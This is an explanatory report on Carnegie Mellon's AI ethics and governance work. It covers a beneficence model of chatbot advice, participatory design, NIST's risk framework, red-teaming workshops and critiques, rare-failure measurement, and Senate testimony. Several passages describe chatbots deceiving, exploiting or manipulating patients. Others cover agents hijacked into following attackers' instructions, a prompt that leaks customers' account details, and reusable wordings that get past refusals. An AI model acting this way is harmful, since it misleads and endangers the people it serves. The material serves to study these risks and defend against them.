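London and Heidari then set two conditions that every interaction must meet. It must not empty Q*, so the person must still have at least one decent life to choose. And for every life that was in M beforehand, the person must afterwards have one that is at least as good on every goal. An interaction that meets both conditions is permissible if nothing else is wrong with it. To be a meaningful benefit, which they also call assistance, it must improve Q* or M. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone usually improves neither, so it is only a weak benefit.

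### A chatbot that advises a patient

Suppose a retired woman with an arthritic knee asks a hospital's chatbot about treatment. She has two main goals, to go hiking and to look after her husband at home. Her options might score as follows, out of 10:

| Option | Hiking | Caring for her husband |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 8 | 3 |
| Physical therapy | 5 | 7 |
| Painkillers alone | 3 | 6 |

Painkillers are worse than physical therapy on both goals, so M contains only surgery and physical therapy. The model does not rank those two, so she has to decide how much hiking is worth to her.

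If the chatbot never mentions physical therapy and she can't learn about it any other way, she loses that option, because information is one of her resources. Surgery is worse for her husband, and painkillers are worse on both counts. The chatbot has broken the second condition even if everything it told her was true. Leaving out painkillers would not have broken it.

Now suppose the chatbot tells her about a program that sends a caregiver to the house while she recovers, which raises surgery's score for caring from 3 to 7. Surgery with this help matches or beats both of her previous best options on every goal, which is a meaningful benefit. The first condition concerns graver harm, such as when advice to stop a heart drug leaves her too disabled to reach any decent life.

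London and Heidari use the scores only as an illustration and do not recommend reducing lives to numbers. They want the model to give engineers and ethicists a shared vocabulary, particularly for the five ways someone can defeat a benefit, and they warn developers against using it to automate ethical checks.

Unjustified paternalism is the best-intentioned of these. The hospital might think therapy is safer and have the chatbot play down surgery, although the woman would accept the risk in order to hike. London and Heidari allow some paternalism, such as pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train. The helper must know what the person would choose if well informed, the person must be missing a crucial fact, there must be no time to tell them, and the intervention must not leave them worse off than the mistake would. A chatbot will seldom meet these conditions, since it can tell the patient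 what she is missing.

Coercion means threatening to make someone worse off without any right to do so. A hospital would be coercing a patient if it refused to book her next appointment until she let it sell her medical records. London and Heidari worry about coercion wherever an online service becomes the only practical route to something people need, such as job openings.

To deceive a person is to shape what she knows so that she makes the choice the deceiver prefers. A chatbot might deceive a patient by exaggerating the wait for surgery, or by letting her believe that it cares about her. London and Heidari warn that people who think a language model has feelings may confide too much in it and follow advice that is bad for them.

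Exploitation is different because its purpose is someone else's gain. If the hospital earns more from surgery than from therapy, it might have the chatbot steer the patient toward surgery without saying anything false. An unfair deal can be exploitative even if she accepts it with full information, because it treats her as a means to the hospital's profit.

Domination is the broadest of the five, and London and Heidari regard the other four as forms of it. It occurs when someone has so much power over a person's information or circumstances that she does what they want, regardless of her own goals. The motive need not be money. For example, a chatbot's owner who disapproved of a treatment on religious grounds could quietly keep thousands of patients away from it.

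These distinctions are useful because each failure needs a different remedy. Checking the chatbot's answers for accuracy would catch some deception but miss a hospital that profits from true statements. Disclosing the hospital's financial interest would help address exploitation, but the remedy for paternalism is to ask the woman about her goals.

Flattery is harder to classify. London and Heidari separate a person's considered values from passing preferences, and a chatbot that tells a user her knee will be fine by the weekend satisfies only a passing preference. Carnegie Mellon's Block Center is funding experiments on sycophancy that could show how much this kind of advice changes decisions. The experiments cover investing, consumer choices, perceptions of fairness and public policy, but not medicine.

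### Can an adviser change what counts as a benefit?

The model judges a benefit by the person's own values and treats those values as fixed, but an adviser can change them. This weakness matters a great deal for chatbots. For example, over months of daily conversation, the chatbot might convince the woman that people her age should give up hiking. If hiking is no longer one of her goals, hiding the surgery takes nothing from her best available lives, and the second condition is satisfied. Sen similarly criticized theories that measure welfare by satisfaction, because people who have long been poor may learn to want very little.

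London and Heidari leave changing values to later work, but their model suggests a reply. It counts only well-informed, considered values, so goals adopted because of false or one-sided information would not qualify. The basic minimums in Q* also stay the same however little a person comes to want. This reply addresses crude manipulation but is less helpful with gradual, honest persuasion, since good doctors change their patients' minds too, and the model has no precise test for when that goes too far.

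Developers also do not know what each user values. Even relatives who make decisions for an incapacitated patient often guess wrong. London and Heidari suggest that developers could design a mass-market product around its users' common life plans. They acknowledge that such a product might help people who are already well off and neglect those who need it more, and their model does not settle whose interests should come first.

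They have not tested it on a working system either. Carnegie Mellon's *Ethics of AI* describes faculty as building technology that is "beneficial by design", a stronger claim than a theoretical paper can support. London does more applied work in AI-CARING, a project led by Georgia Tech to develop AI assistants for older adults living at home. Developers of these assistants still have to find out what users want from them.

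### Letting affected people set the goals

One way to find out is participatory design, in which the people a technology will affect help design it, ideally starting with its purpose. The method began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, as Magana Arango and Shilton recount in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*. Trade unions and researchers used it to give workers a say as computers arrived in their workplaces. The sessions in which hotel housekeepers redesigned their room-assignment app belong to this tradition.

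Participants can have very different amounts of power. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" runs from empty gestures at the bottom, through consultation and partnership, to citizen control at the top. A hospital that asked patients to choose between two screen layouts for its chatbot would be low on the ladder, while one that let patients decide whether to have a chatbot at all would be much higher.

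Heidari, Michael Feffer and other Carnegie Mellon authors examined how machine learning researchers approach participation in a 2023 survey, *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*. They criticized a tendency to reduce participation to collecting preferences, often by having people choose between options and fitting a model to their answers. This makes it easy to gather many opinions but serves only part of the purpose of participation. A patient might be able to say that she prefers short answers to long ones, but not that she would rather talk to a nurse.

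Studies of actual projects reach similar conclusions. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that many projects take the use of AI for granted and ask people only for suggestions about the design. None of the AI practitioners interviewed for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reported setting a system's objectives together with its users or others it would affect. One described pressure from management to "get the answers that we want". The interviewees seem to have cared more than most about involving others, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

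Lack of technical knowledge is a weak reason to exclude people from the design of AI systems that affect them. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), a Carnegie Mellon study, notes that developers may ask affected people about a system's interface but not about its model or the problem it is meant to solve. The researchers used comic-strip panels to explain each part of a tool that ranks unhoused people for housing. Unhoused people and frontline workers then gave specific criticisms of the tool's goal and data.

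It is less clear how much participation changes the finished system. Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 projects and described the link between participation and trustworthy AI as "complex and unproven". *The Right to AI* (2025) found that the successful projects among its nine examples involved local people early and kept them involved, but nine examples cannot show that this caused the success. The critics' evidence is also incomplete. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues interviewed researchers and practitioners, and they acknowledge that they still need to ask participants how much say they want.

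### What 295 people hoped for and feared

ParticipAI, a project led by Maarten Sap with seed money from the Block Center, asked the public about the purpose of AI. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey described two imaginary technologies. "Tech-X" resembled the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10" was a version from five to ten years later with expert knowledge and connections to other devices. Current AI systems already do much of what the survey described for Tech-X 10.

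Participants listed tasks for each technology and picked the one they thought it would change most. They described the benefits of using AI for that task and the harm it could do if someone misused it or it worked badly. Then they described what people would lose and gain if nobody ever developed this use. Finally, they said whether anyone should develop it. The survey took about 25 minutes.

Medicine was the most popular field, at 14 percent of the chosen tasks, followed by education and research at about 11 percent each. About 30 percent of the tasks concerned personal life, such as planning family meals, and only 11 percent concerned work. The most common benefit, which 36 percent mentioned, was saving time and effort in personal life.

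Their fears depended on whether they were imagining misuse or failure:

| Harm | Mentioned for misuse | Mentioned for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal financial loss | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Mental harm | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Loss of privacy or data security | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Human extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |

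About 17 people brought up extinction when asked about misuse, although nobody had suggested it to them. Each person was writing about a single task, and someone who had chosen meal planning had little reason to mention extinction, so this number can't be used to estimate how many Americans fear it.

In the final decision, 83 percent favored developing the use they had chosen. The best predictor of their answer was how much they thought people would lose without it. Their ratings of its potential harm had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance, although the effect was clearer once the researchers accounted for people's confidence. Mun and colleagues conclude that risk assessments should also cover what happens if nobody builds a system. That seems sensible, but people answered the questions about not developing the use just before the final decision, so those questions may have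 been fresher in their minds. The researchers acknowledge that the order could have affected the answers.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Dilemmas* reports that many participants realized, after reflection, that some technologies might be better left undeveloped. The survey does not show this change of mind, because nobody gave an opinion on the specific use they had chosen before thinking through its effects. Only about 50 people opposed their chosen use, and more than half of them had said at the start that Tech-X should not exist.

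The sample doesn't represent the public either. The researchers recruited equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups, which brought in a wide range of views but left white participants at 30 percent, roughly half their share of American adults. Everyone answered in English and was comfortable enough online to use Prolific. GPT-4 sorted about three-quarters of the written answers into the researchers' categories, and its choices matched those of human coders only moderately well on some questions. The study is a good source on the kinds of hopes and fears people have, but its percentages are rough.

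Sap wants to involve people at every stage of development. His survey counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because no company or agency had agreed to act on the answers. His example of a dilemma is a chatbot that comforts people with depression but might encourage some of them to harm themselves. A survey can show that people care about both outcomes, but someone still has to decide whether to release the chatbot.

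### The voters' guide and the conferences

Heidari was leading the Block Center's Responsible AI initiative when it published a voter guide on February 15, 2024, warning that generative AI could produce convincing fake images, video and audio. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) quoted her calling such fabrication "a real threat to our democracy". In the terms of *Beneficent Intelligence*, the danger was deception and perhaps domination.

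Carnegie Mellon University's *The Responsible Voter's Guide to GenAI and Political Campaigning* told readers to step back from shocking posts and check their claims and sources. It also included questions to ask candidates, such as who in the campaign was accountable for enforcing its AI rules, and a letter urging elected representatives to support stronger regulation. The letter made the guide advocacy as well as voter education. The university has not published evidence of how many people used the guide or whether it helped them recognize fakes.

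The K&L Gates Initiative mostly reaches outsiders through conferences. The first, in April 2018, covered broad themes such as fair access to technology and trust between people and machines (Simmons and Mattera, 2018, *Experts Discuss Ethical, Social and Policy Issues of Artificial Intelligence*). The initiative held more conferences in 2023 and 2025, and smaller events, including a 2024 workshop on red-teaming.

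The K&L Gates–CMU conference in March 2025 was about generative AI, and some speakers looked beyond present harms. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department, said that systems able to replace a year of a person's work would bring "mind-boggling" possibilities for risk, and that people had less time to prepare than they thought. Snyder's *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates–CMU Conference* also quotes Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies how smaller AI risks can accumulate, on how hard it is to measure risk well enough to enforce rules.

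The initiative chose a narrower subject, AI in medicine, for November 2026. London and Heidari's ideas fit it well. Carnegie Mellon announced a session on "Promoting Benefit and Avoiding Harm" with Matthew Liao, director of New York University's bioethics center. Another session, on the difficulties of developing AI for health care, was to feature Hana El-Samad of the biotechnology company Altos Labs and Mark Sendak, whose company, Vega Health, helps hospitals choose and monitor AI tools. Sendak's experience should help him explain where these tools fail, though his company also depends on hospitals continuing to buy them.

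## Measuring AI risk with NIST

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Carnegie Mellon faculty contributed to it. Rayid Ghani, for instance, spoke on a panel at one of NIST's drafting workshops. The university has since helped NIST work out how to apply the framework, how to red-team generative AI, and how to tell whether a test of an AI system is valid.

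### One county tool and four functions

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Allegheny County's tool for ranking homeless people for housing can illustrate them, although the county introduced it in 2020, before the framework existed. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, the county has about 800 beds for close to 1,000 homeless people.

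Governing comes first and continues throughout. The county decides who is responsible for the tool, who can switch it off, how often outsiders check it, and what a caseworker should do when a score looks wrong. Carnegie Mellon University counts the county's outside fairness reviews and staff checks of the tool as part of governing.

Mapping means describing the system and what could go wrong. The county would write down what the score is for, who receives one, who acts on it and who could lose out. There are nearly 200 more people than beds, so a score that is too low can leave someone on the street. People who recently moved to the county are one group to watch, because the models rely on county records, which may contain little information about them.

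Measuring puts numbers on those risks, and what a team measures depends on what it has mapped. The county's scores, for example, were similar across racial groups but did not narrow the racial gap in who received housing. If a team had mapped only the software, it would have compared the scores, found them fair and stopped. Mapping the whole process of getting housing would have led it to count who received housing as well.

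Managing means deciding what to do about the results, starting with the worst risks. The county might change its rules on who is eligible for housing or stop using the tool. If it kept the tool, it would continue to check the results.

The AI RMF is general, so NIST offers a playbook with more detailed steps. It also encourages "profiles", which adapt the framework to a sector such as lending or a technology such as language models.

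### The July 2023 workshop

In July 2023 the Block Center and NIST held a two-day workshop at Carnegie Mellon on how organizations could put the AI RMF into practice. Jodi Forlizzi, Hoda Heidari and Ghani helped organize it. Besides the county's tool, participants discussed the housekeeping software that Forlizzi had studied and several other cases. Banks wanted to estimate the creditworthiness of people with little banking history but had poor data on them. Some cities used AI to decide which roads to repair first. Staff noticed that it tended to favor the wealthiest neighborhoods, and its developers refused to share their code. Participants also considered a vendor that trims police body-camera footage to save storage. If the vendor used AI, it might cut events that should have stayed in.

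The workshop's white paper drew four conclusions. Evaluators should judge an AI system in the social setting where people use it. Governments should write risk management into their purchasing rules. Developers should involve more of the people their systems affect. Workers and the public need better education about AI. The road repair case shows why purchasing is important. City staff could see the pattern but could not find its cause without the developers' help, and a city has the most power to demand that help before it signs the contract. The other three conclusions are sensible but general, and none gives a test that a system could fail.

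There is no sign that NIST changed the framework as a result. Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official, spoke at the workshop, and the university wrote the white paper in coordination with the agency. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk* reports that the Block Center would fund faculty ideas that came out of the event, which explains the AI RMF projects on its seed fund list. NIST also received advice from elsewhere. That October, TRAILS, another federally funded AI institute, held a workshop on the measure function alone. In July 2024, the National Academies (2024) held one on human and organizational risks, intended to inform more detailed guidance to accompany the AI RMF. Heidari helped plan it, which gave Carnegie Mellon another way to share its ideas with NIST, but it is hard to trace any of those ideas to a NIST document.

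### Good process and safe systems

The main criticism of voluntary frameworks is that organizations can use them to document good process without showing that a system is safe. The AI RMF sets no maximum level of risk and lets each organization choose its own. A county could assign responsibilities, map the harms, measure a large racial gap, accept it and truthfully say that it had followed the framework. It could also ignore the framework. Ramayya Krishnan has proposed requiring federal agencies to use it, which would address the problem of agencies ignoring it but would still not show that their systems are safe.

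Defenders reply that nobody has a direct measure of safety to use instead. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI security research group, points out that software engineers had the same difficulty. Over 30 years they moved from testing finished programs by attacking them to analyzing code and design, and then to process standards such as BSIMM, a catalog of what companies do to keep their software secure. The institute thinks a similar approach will probably work for AI. Gary McGraw, one of its founders, helped create BSIMM, so the institute is partly defending his method. The same objection also applies to BSIMM as to the AI RMF, since a company can follow common practice and still sell insecure software.

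A better defense of the framework is that process determines which tests people run. People would have to see that the score was only one step toward housing before they would count who received it. If this is why the framework is valuable, its value depends on how good the tests are, and in 2023 policymakers mentioned red-teaming more than any other test.

### The red-teaming workshop

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming by July 26, 2024. In February 2024, the Block Center and the K&L Gates Initiative held a workshop to help with the guidelines. Speakers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

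Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records that speakers had not agreed on what red-teaming was. Some asked whether it needed an adversary or whether any search for flaws would count. Speakers also worried that extreme material could distress testers. One panel recommended a central body to receive reports of AI failures, modeled on the computer emergency response teams that handle security flaws. Carnegie Mellon has run the first of these teams since 1988.

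The white paper concluded that the field needed a working definition and common standards, that the makeup of a red team matters, and that testers should examine whole systems as well as the models inside them. It added that markets and regulation would shape how companies carry out red-teaming. Heidari also presented her own group's findings, which anticipated several of these points.

### Is red-teaming security theater?

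In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), all at Carnegie Mellon, asked whether red-teaming made AI safer or was "security theater", a show of protection that does little. They searched news stories and company reports for recent exercises and found six. Five tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also reviewed 104 papers on red-teaming and related attacks.

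The six exercises had little in common. Their results depended heavily on who did the testing:

| Red team | Time and access | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online workers or event visitors | About 30 to 50 minutes per task, through an ordinary interface | Risks that take longer to attack |
| Chosen experts | Few limits on time, and sometimes a model without its safeguards | Risks outside the experts' fields |
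| Other language models | Usually full access to the model's inner workings | Harms absent from the data used to recognize bad answers |

In some exercises, testers looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while in others they looked for anything "harmful". Companies hoped that broad instructions would produce a variety of attacks, but testers with little time tended to repeat whatever had worked. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of harmful output. One company released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks.

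Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This may be because of how the researchers searched for cases. Companies mostly publish reports about models they have released, so a model that red-teaming had stopped would probably not have appeared in the search. A stronger reason for concern is that outsiders often could not find out whether a company had fixed the problems its testers found. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company says that it tested a model but not what it found or fixed.

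They also argue that research concentrates on the wrong harms. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with output whose danger people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with output they considered unacceptable anywhere, such as private information. But they put bomb-making instructions in the first group because these might be acceptable in some contexts. Many people who work on AI safety would object to that classification, so the count is poor evidence that researchers neglect serious dangers.

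Feffer and colleagues want companies to keep red-teaming, which in all six cases found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions for each stage. Before an exercise, organizers should state which version of the model they are testing, what threat concerns them and how much risk they would accept. During it, they should record who is testing, with what instructions and access, and whether a real attacker would have similar resources. Afterwards, they should say who will see the results, who will fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes. The question about acceptable risk is probably the most important, because if no result would count as a failure, the exercise can't give a company a reason to hold the model back.

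Doubts about red teaming have persisted since the six exercises, which are now several years old. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well the practice works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argued that testers still focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

### NIST after the order

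On the day of the deadline, NIST released a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, the closest it came to the guidelines the order required. By January 2025 it had issued final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, but the misuse guidance was still a draft, according to NIST (2025). President Donald Trump revoked the order that month, which ended NIST's obligation to finish the guidance, and it is unclear whether NIST ever did. The revocation did not withdraw the finished reports, and researchers at NIST and Carnegie Mellon were still using the risk categories from the generative AI profile in 2026.

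NIST's role in AI then changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July the White House's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF. By March 2026, CAISI's tasks included building national security evaluations and assessing leading Chinese models. NIST (2026) also lists agreements with three leading AI companies that give CAISI access to models before and after release. Carnegie Mellon is among its research partners.

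NIST's new spending followed similar priorities. Werner (2025) reported in *NIST Invests $20 Million With MITRE to Boost AI in Manufacturing* that the agency announced the money in December 2025 for two centers run by MITRE, one on AI in manufacturing and the other on protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. The $20 million was more than three times NIST's award to AIMSEC. In 2026 NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST (2026) says this work includes ways to identify agents and control what they may do.

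These changes shift NIST's focus toward the dangers of powerful models and away from the fairness problems that took up much of the 2023 workshop. A city whose road repair software favors wealthy neighborhoods can still use the AI RMF, but there will probably be less new federal research on its problem.

Red-teaming continued after the policy changed. In a competition that NIST describes, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by getting them to follow an attacker's instructions. They succeeded at least once against every leading model they targeted. The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked, and the more capable ones were not always safer. A well-run exercise can therefore help a buyer compare products, but it does not measure how often a product will fail in ordinary use.

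### AIMSEC and valid measurement

AIMSEC is part of Heinz College. NIST funded it with $6 million, and Krishnan directs its research. AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into four phases: defining what the system is for, testing the model on existing data, red-teaming it, and trying it out with real users. It recommends starting tests early in development, when changes are easier to make.

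A valid measurement captures the quality that matters. Suppose a bank asks a chatbot 100 questions about banking rules and the chatbot gets 90 right. This is weak evidence that it can help staff write a report on a suspicious payment, which is a different task. The bank also needs a comparison, since 90 percent is good if its staff score 80 and poor if they score 98.

Chance also affects a model's score. Future Ethics explains in its summary of a 2026 NIST report that evaluators often confuse a model's score on particular questions with its general accuracy. If the bank drew its 100 questions at random from a much larger set, the chatbot's accuracy on the whole set could plausibly be between 84 and 96 percent. Asking the same 100 questions again would not narrow that range much, but asking new ones would.

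Researchers from NIST and Carnegie Mellon worked on making AI tests resemble real tasks. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), Choong, Greene and colleagues spoke to 17 experts in financial services about how their organizations use AI. The experts used a worksheet to describe the users, the intended results, the possible harms and how they would judge success. Six uses came out of these conversations, including drafting credit memos and helping call center staff. A language model then expanded the six uses into 107 test scenarios in three steps, and people checked its output after each step.

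Nobody has yet used the scenarios to test an AI system, and the researchers have not formally tested their checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready. Some results will also be hard to measure even with a good scenario. A bank can count how many reports of suspicious activity AI helps it file, but it rarely learns whether a report helped the police. All six uses were internal, perhaps because the experts felt that they "can't get it wrong" with customers. The scenarios may therefore miss the uses that affect the public most.

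AIMSEC's other work in 2026 included MARS, which is free software for testing AI systems in a controlled environment, and a workshop with Microsoft Research on evaluating AI agents. Krishnan and two colleagues also proposed a national network of accredited sites for testing software safely.

Carnegie Mellon University lists six AIMSEC publications from 2025 and 14 from the first half of 2026. The list includes work by affiliated faculty whether or not the center paid for it, and some entries have little to do with safety testing, such as a study of cultural details in stories written by AI. The grant was meant to produce a practical taxonomy of threats against language models and a set of attacks for testing new ones. Judging by the titles, neither had appeared by mid-2026, though several papers examine how well models withstand attacks.

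HigherGov's grant record, *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, lists an end date of October 1, 2026, but the center was still holding events later that month. It may have received an extension, had money left or found another source of funding. The record dates from 2024, so it would not show any of these.

### Estimating very rare failures

AIMSEC has studied how to measure the reliability of models that rarely fail. A test of a few hundred questions can't distinguish a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time from one that is right 99.999 percent of the time, even though the first makes 1,000 mistakes in a million answers and the second makes ten. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about 10 million random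 questions.

The method needs fewer tests because failures cluster. The researchers took school math problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, a fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82 percent of a small OpenAI model's mistakes on this problem came when the fraction was 2/7. For instance, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

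The method looks for such trouble spots and tests them more heavily. It starts with random questions and records which names and numbers appear in the failures. It makes those values somewhat more likely in the next batch, and repeats this ten times. The final test keeps a share of random questions so no kind of question drops out.

A test full of hard questions would exaggerate the failure rate, so the method gives each failure less weight the more it favored that question:

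estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ f(Z_i) × P(Z_i)/Q(Z_i)

Here N is the number of questions, and f(Z_i) is 1 if the model fails question Z_i and 0 otherwise. P is the chance of drawing that question at random, and Q is the chance of drawing it under the new method.

Suppose 1 percent of all questions contain a troublesome number, and the model fails 5 percent of those and no others. Its true failure rate is 0.05 percent. In 2,000 random questions, a tester would expect one failure but might easily see none or three. If half of the 2,000 questions contained the troublesome number, the tester would expect 50 failures. Those questions would be 50 times as common as in a random test, so the tester would count each failure as one-fiftieth. The estimate would still be one failure in 2,000, or 0.05 percent, but a random test would need about 50 times as many questions to be as precise.

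The reduction in test questions varied widely. For one problem, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer questions to test a small Google model, but for another the method gave no reduction because the model's mistakes were more spread out. The results also showed differences between models that would look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9 percent accurate, but their estimated failures per million ranged from 254 to 614.

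The researchers tested only small models, and only on problems with a known answer. They usually had a model answer each question several times and scored the most common answer, which removes random slips and makes the remaining failures easier to find. The method may work less well when a chatbot is asked only once, as most people do. The researchers also took all their questions from templates, so they could not find weaknesses that the templates didn't cover.

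An average failure rate describes ordinary use better than deliberate misuse. A model might refuse dangerous requests 99.999 percent of the time, but someone who finds a wording that gets past its refusals can keep using it.

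## Testimony and advice in Washington

NIST can publish guidance on AI, but only Congress or the White House can make federal agencies follow it. In the autumn of 2023, shortly before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, three Carnegie Mellon professors told senators what they thought the government should require. Ramayya Krishnan spoke about transparency, Rayid Ghani about how agencies buy AI, and Jodi Forlizzi about workers.

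### How a hearing works

Professors usually testify because a Senate or House committee invites them. The majority party chooses the subject and most of the witnesses, and the minority normally chooses at least one. Each witness submits a written statement, summarizes it aloud in about five minutes and takes questions. Members can send more questions afterwards, and the committee eventually prints the statements, discussion and written answers together.

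Krishnan testified on September 12 at a hearing that lasted just under two hours. Senators then had two weeks to send questions, and the witnesses had two more weeks to answer. Six senators sent Krishnan questions, including two who had not attended. The Senate Commerce Committee published the full record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), after that Congress had ended.

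Witnesses also compete for attention. Ghani appeared two days after Krishnan. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024) shows that Republicans at his hearing spent much of their time on a different subject. Their witness, the journalist Michael Shellenberger, spoke about government pressure on social media companies. Senator Josh Hawley questioned only him, on that subject and on the origins of Covid-19.

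After a hearing, committee staff do much of the work of turning useful ideas into legislation. Lenhart (2026) writes in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that Congress has just over half as many committee staff as it did at the peak in the early 1990s, and that lobbyists often influence or even write bills. A professor with a specific proposal may therefore be welcome, but there are fewer staff to develop it.

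### Krishnan's four proposals

In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Krishnan (2023) complained that leading vendors would not disclose what data they had used to train their models or how they had tried to prevent harmful answers. He thought this was urgent because people were considering these models for high-stakes applications. His first recommendation was that Congress require every federal agency to use the AI RMF whenever it designed, bought or used AI.

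Krishnan also wanted a law requiring all models that produce content to label it as AI-made, with a tool to detect the label. A developer can hide a watermark, a pattern that software can recognize, in an image's pixels, or attach a record of how the image was made. He pointed out that AI companies need such labels too, because they train new models on material from the internet and have to know how much of it came from older models. He acknowledged that marking text was still difficult.

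For high-stakes applications, Krishnan proposed two documents. One would describe the training data, as a nutrition label lists ingredients, and an independent auditor would verify it. The other would report how the system performed in tests based on NIST standards. If a hospital wanted software that warns of a dangerous infection, the developer would have to show where its patient records came from, what right it had to use them and how it had checked them for bias. An auditor would then measure how often the software missed sick patients, and the hospital would have to wait for the results before using it.

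Krishnan's most ambitious idea was a national response team for AI failures. He modeled it on Carnegie Mellon's computer emergency response team, which the government set up after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet. The new team would collect reports of failures, test models and recommend fixes. For instance, if a bank discovered that a certain prompt made its chatbot reveal customers' account details, the team could find out whether other chatbots had the same flaw and warn their owners. Krishnan also wanted the team to help the government respond quickly to national security problems, and gave chemical and biological weapons as an example.

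Krishnan and Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science, had already made this proposal in an opinion article in The Hill that July, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*. At the hearing, Krishnan suggested that federally funded research centers could set up the team quickly, and he named the Software Engineering Institute as one example. Carnegie Mellon runs the institute, which houses the original computer security team. The university has more experience of this work than almost anyone, but it also stood to gain from the contract.

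Senators mostly asked for help with problems they were already working on. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee, asked how the government should deal with deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio. Krishnan told her that a response team could track deepfakes across countries even if their makers ignored the labeling rules.

His written answers covered more topics. Senator Peter Welch asked whether one agency should regulate AI. Krishnan preferred to leave existing agencies in charge of fields such as lending and hiring, give them more money and expertise, and add a new commission to coordinate standards with other countries. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked what data policymakers needed on AI and jobs. He replied that federal statistics represent the whole population but arrive too slowly, while companies such as LinkedIn have faster data that leave many people out. He recommended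 combining the two, as did the National Academies committee on AI and work a year later.

### Objections to the proposals

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, criticized the audits most directly. In a letter to the subcommittee, he argued that an accountant can check whether a ledger adds up, but nobody can calculate the correct amount of safety or privacy for an algorithm. Developers also update some systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before the auditor finished it.

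Thierer was right that measurement can't settle everything. An auditor can count how many infections the hospital's software misses, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. Krishnan partly anticipated this by asking NIST to write standards for each field. He also proposed continuous monitoring, which would help with updates. Much of the data document would also resemble ordinary accounting, since a developer either had permission to use a set of patient records or did not.

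The two industry witnesses disagreed. Victoria Espinel, who leads BSA, a trade group for makers of business software, supported federal use of the AI RMF but also wanted a law requiring companies to assess high-risk uses of AI every year. Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, thought the government should first find out where existing laws fell short and wait for international standards. Espinel's position was surprisingly strict for an industry group, but companies would have written the assessments themselves, whereas Krishnan wanted outside auditors.

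Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, urged Congress to "pause before we regulate". He compared Espinel's assessments to federal environmental reviews, which he said averaged more than 600 pages and took four and a half years. She replied that a law could restrict the assessments to a few subjects, such as a system's purpose, its known limits and the data behind it.

Cruz also asked Krishnan how often the best tools mistake authentic images for AI-made ones. Krishnan referred him to four papers and gave no figure. Krishnan's proposal depended mainly on tools that read a label, which is easier than judging an unlabeled image from its appearance. But he conceded to another senator that images from some freely available models would never be labeled, so people would still need to judge unlabeled images.

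Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights group WITNESS, warned that people might trust propaganda because it had the right label, or dismiss a citizen journalist's genuine video because it had none. He thought labels should show how someone made an image without revealing who made it, particularly because authoritarian governments might use the labels to track people.

### What became of Krishnan's proposals

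Senator Jerry Moran said at the same hearing that he had already written an amendment to the annual defense bill requiring agencies to use the AI RMF. Krishnan's testimony therefore gave expert support to an idea Moran already had. Moran and Senator Mark Warner introduced the idea as a separate bill that November, but it did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2025.

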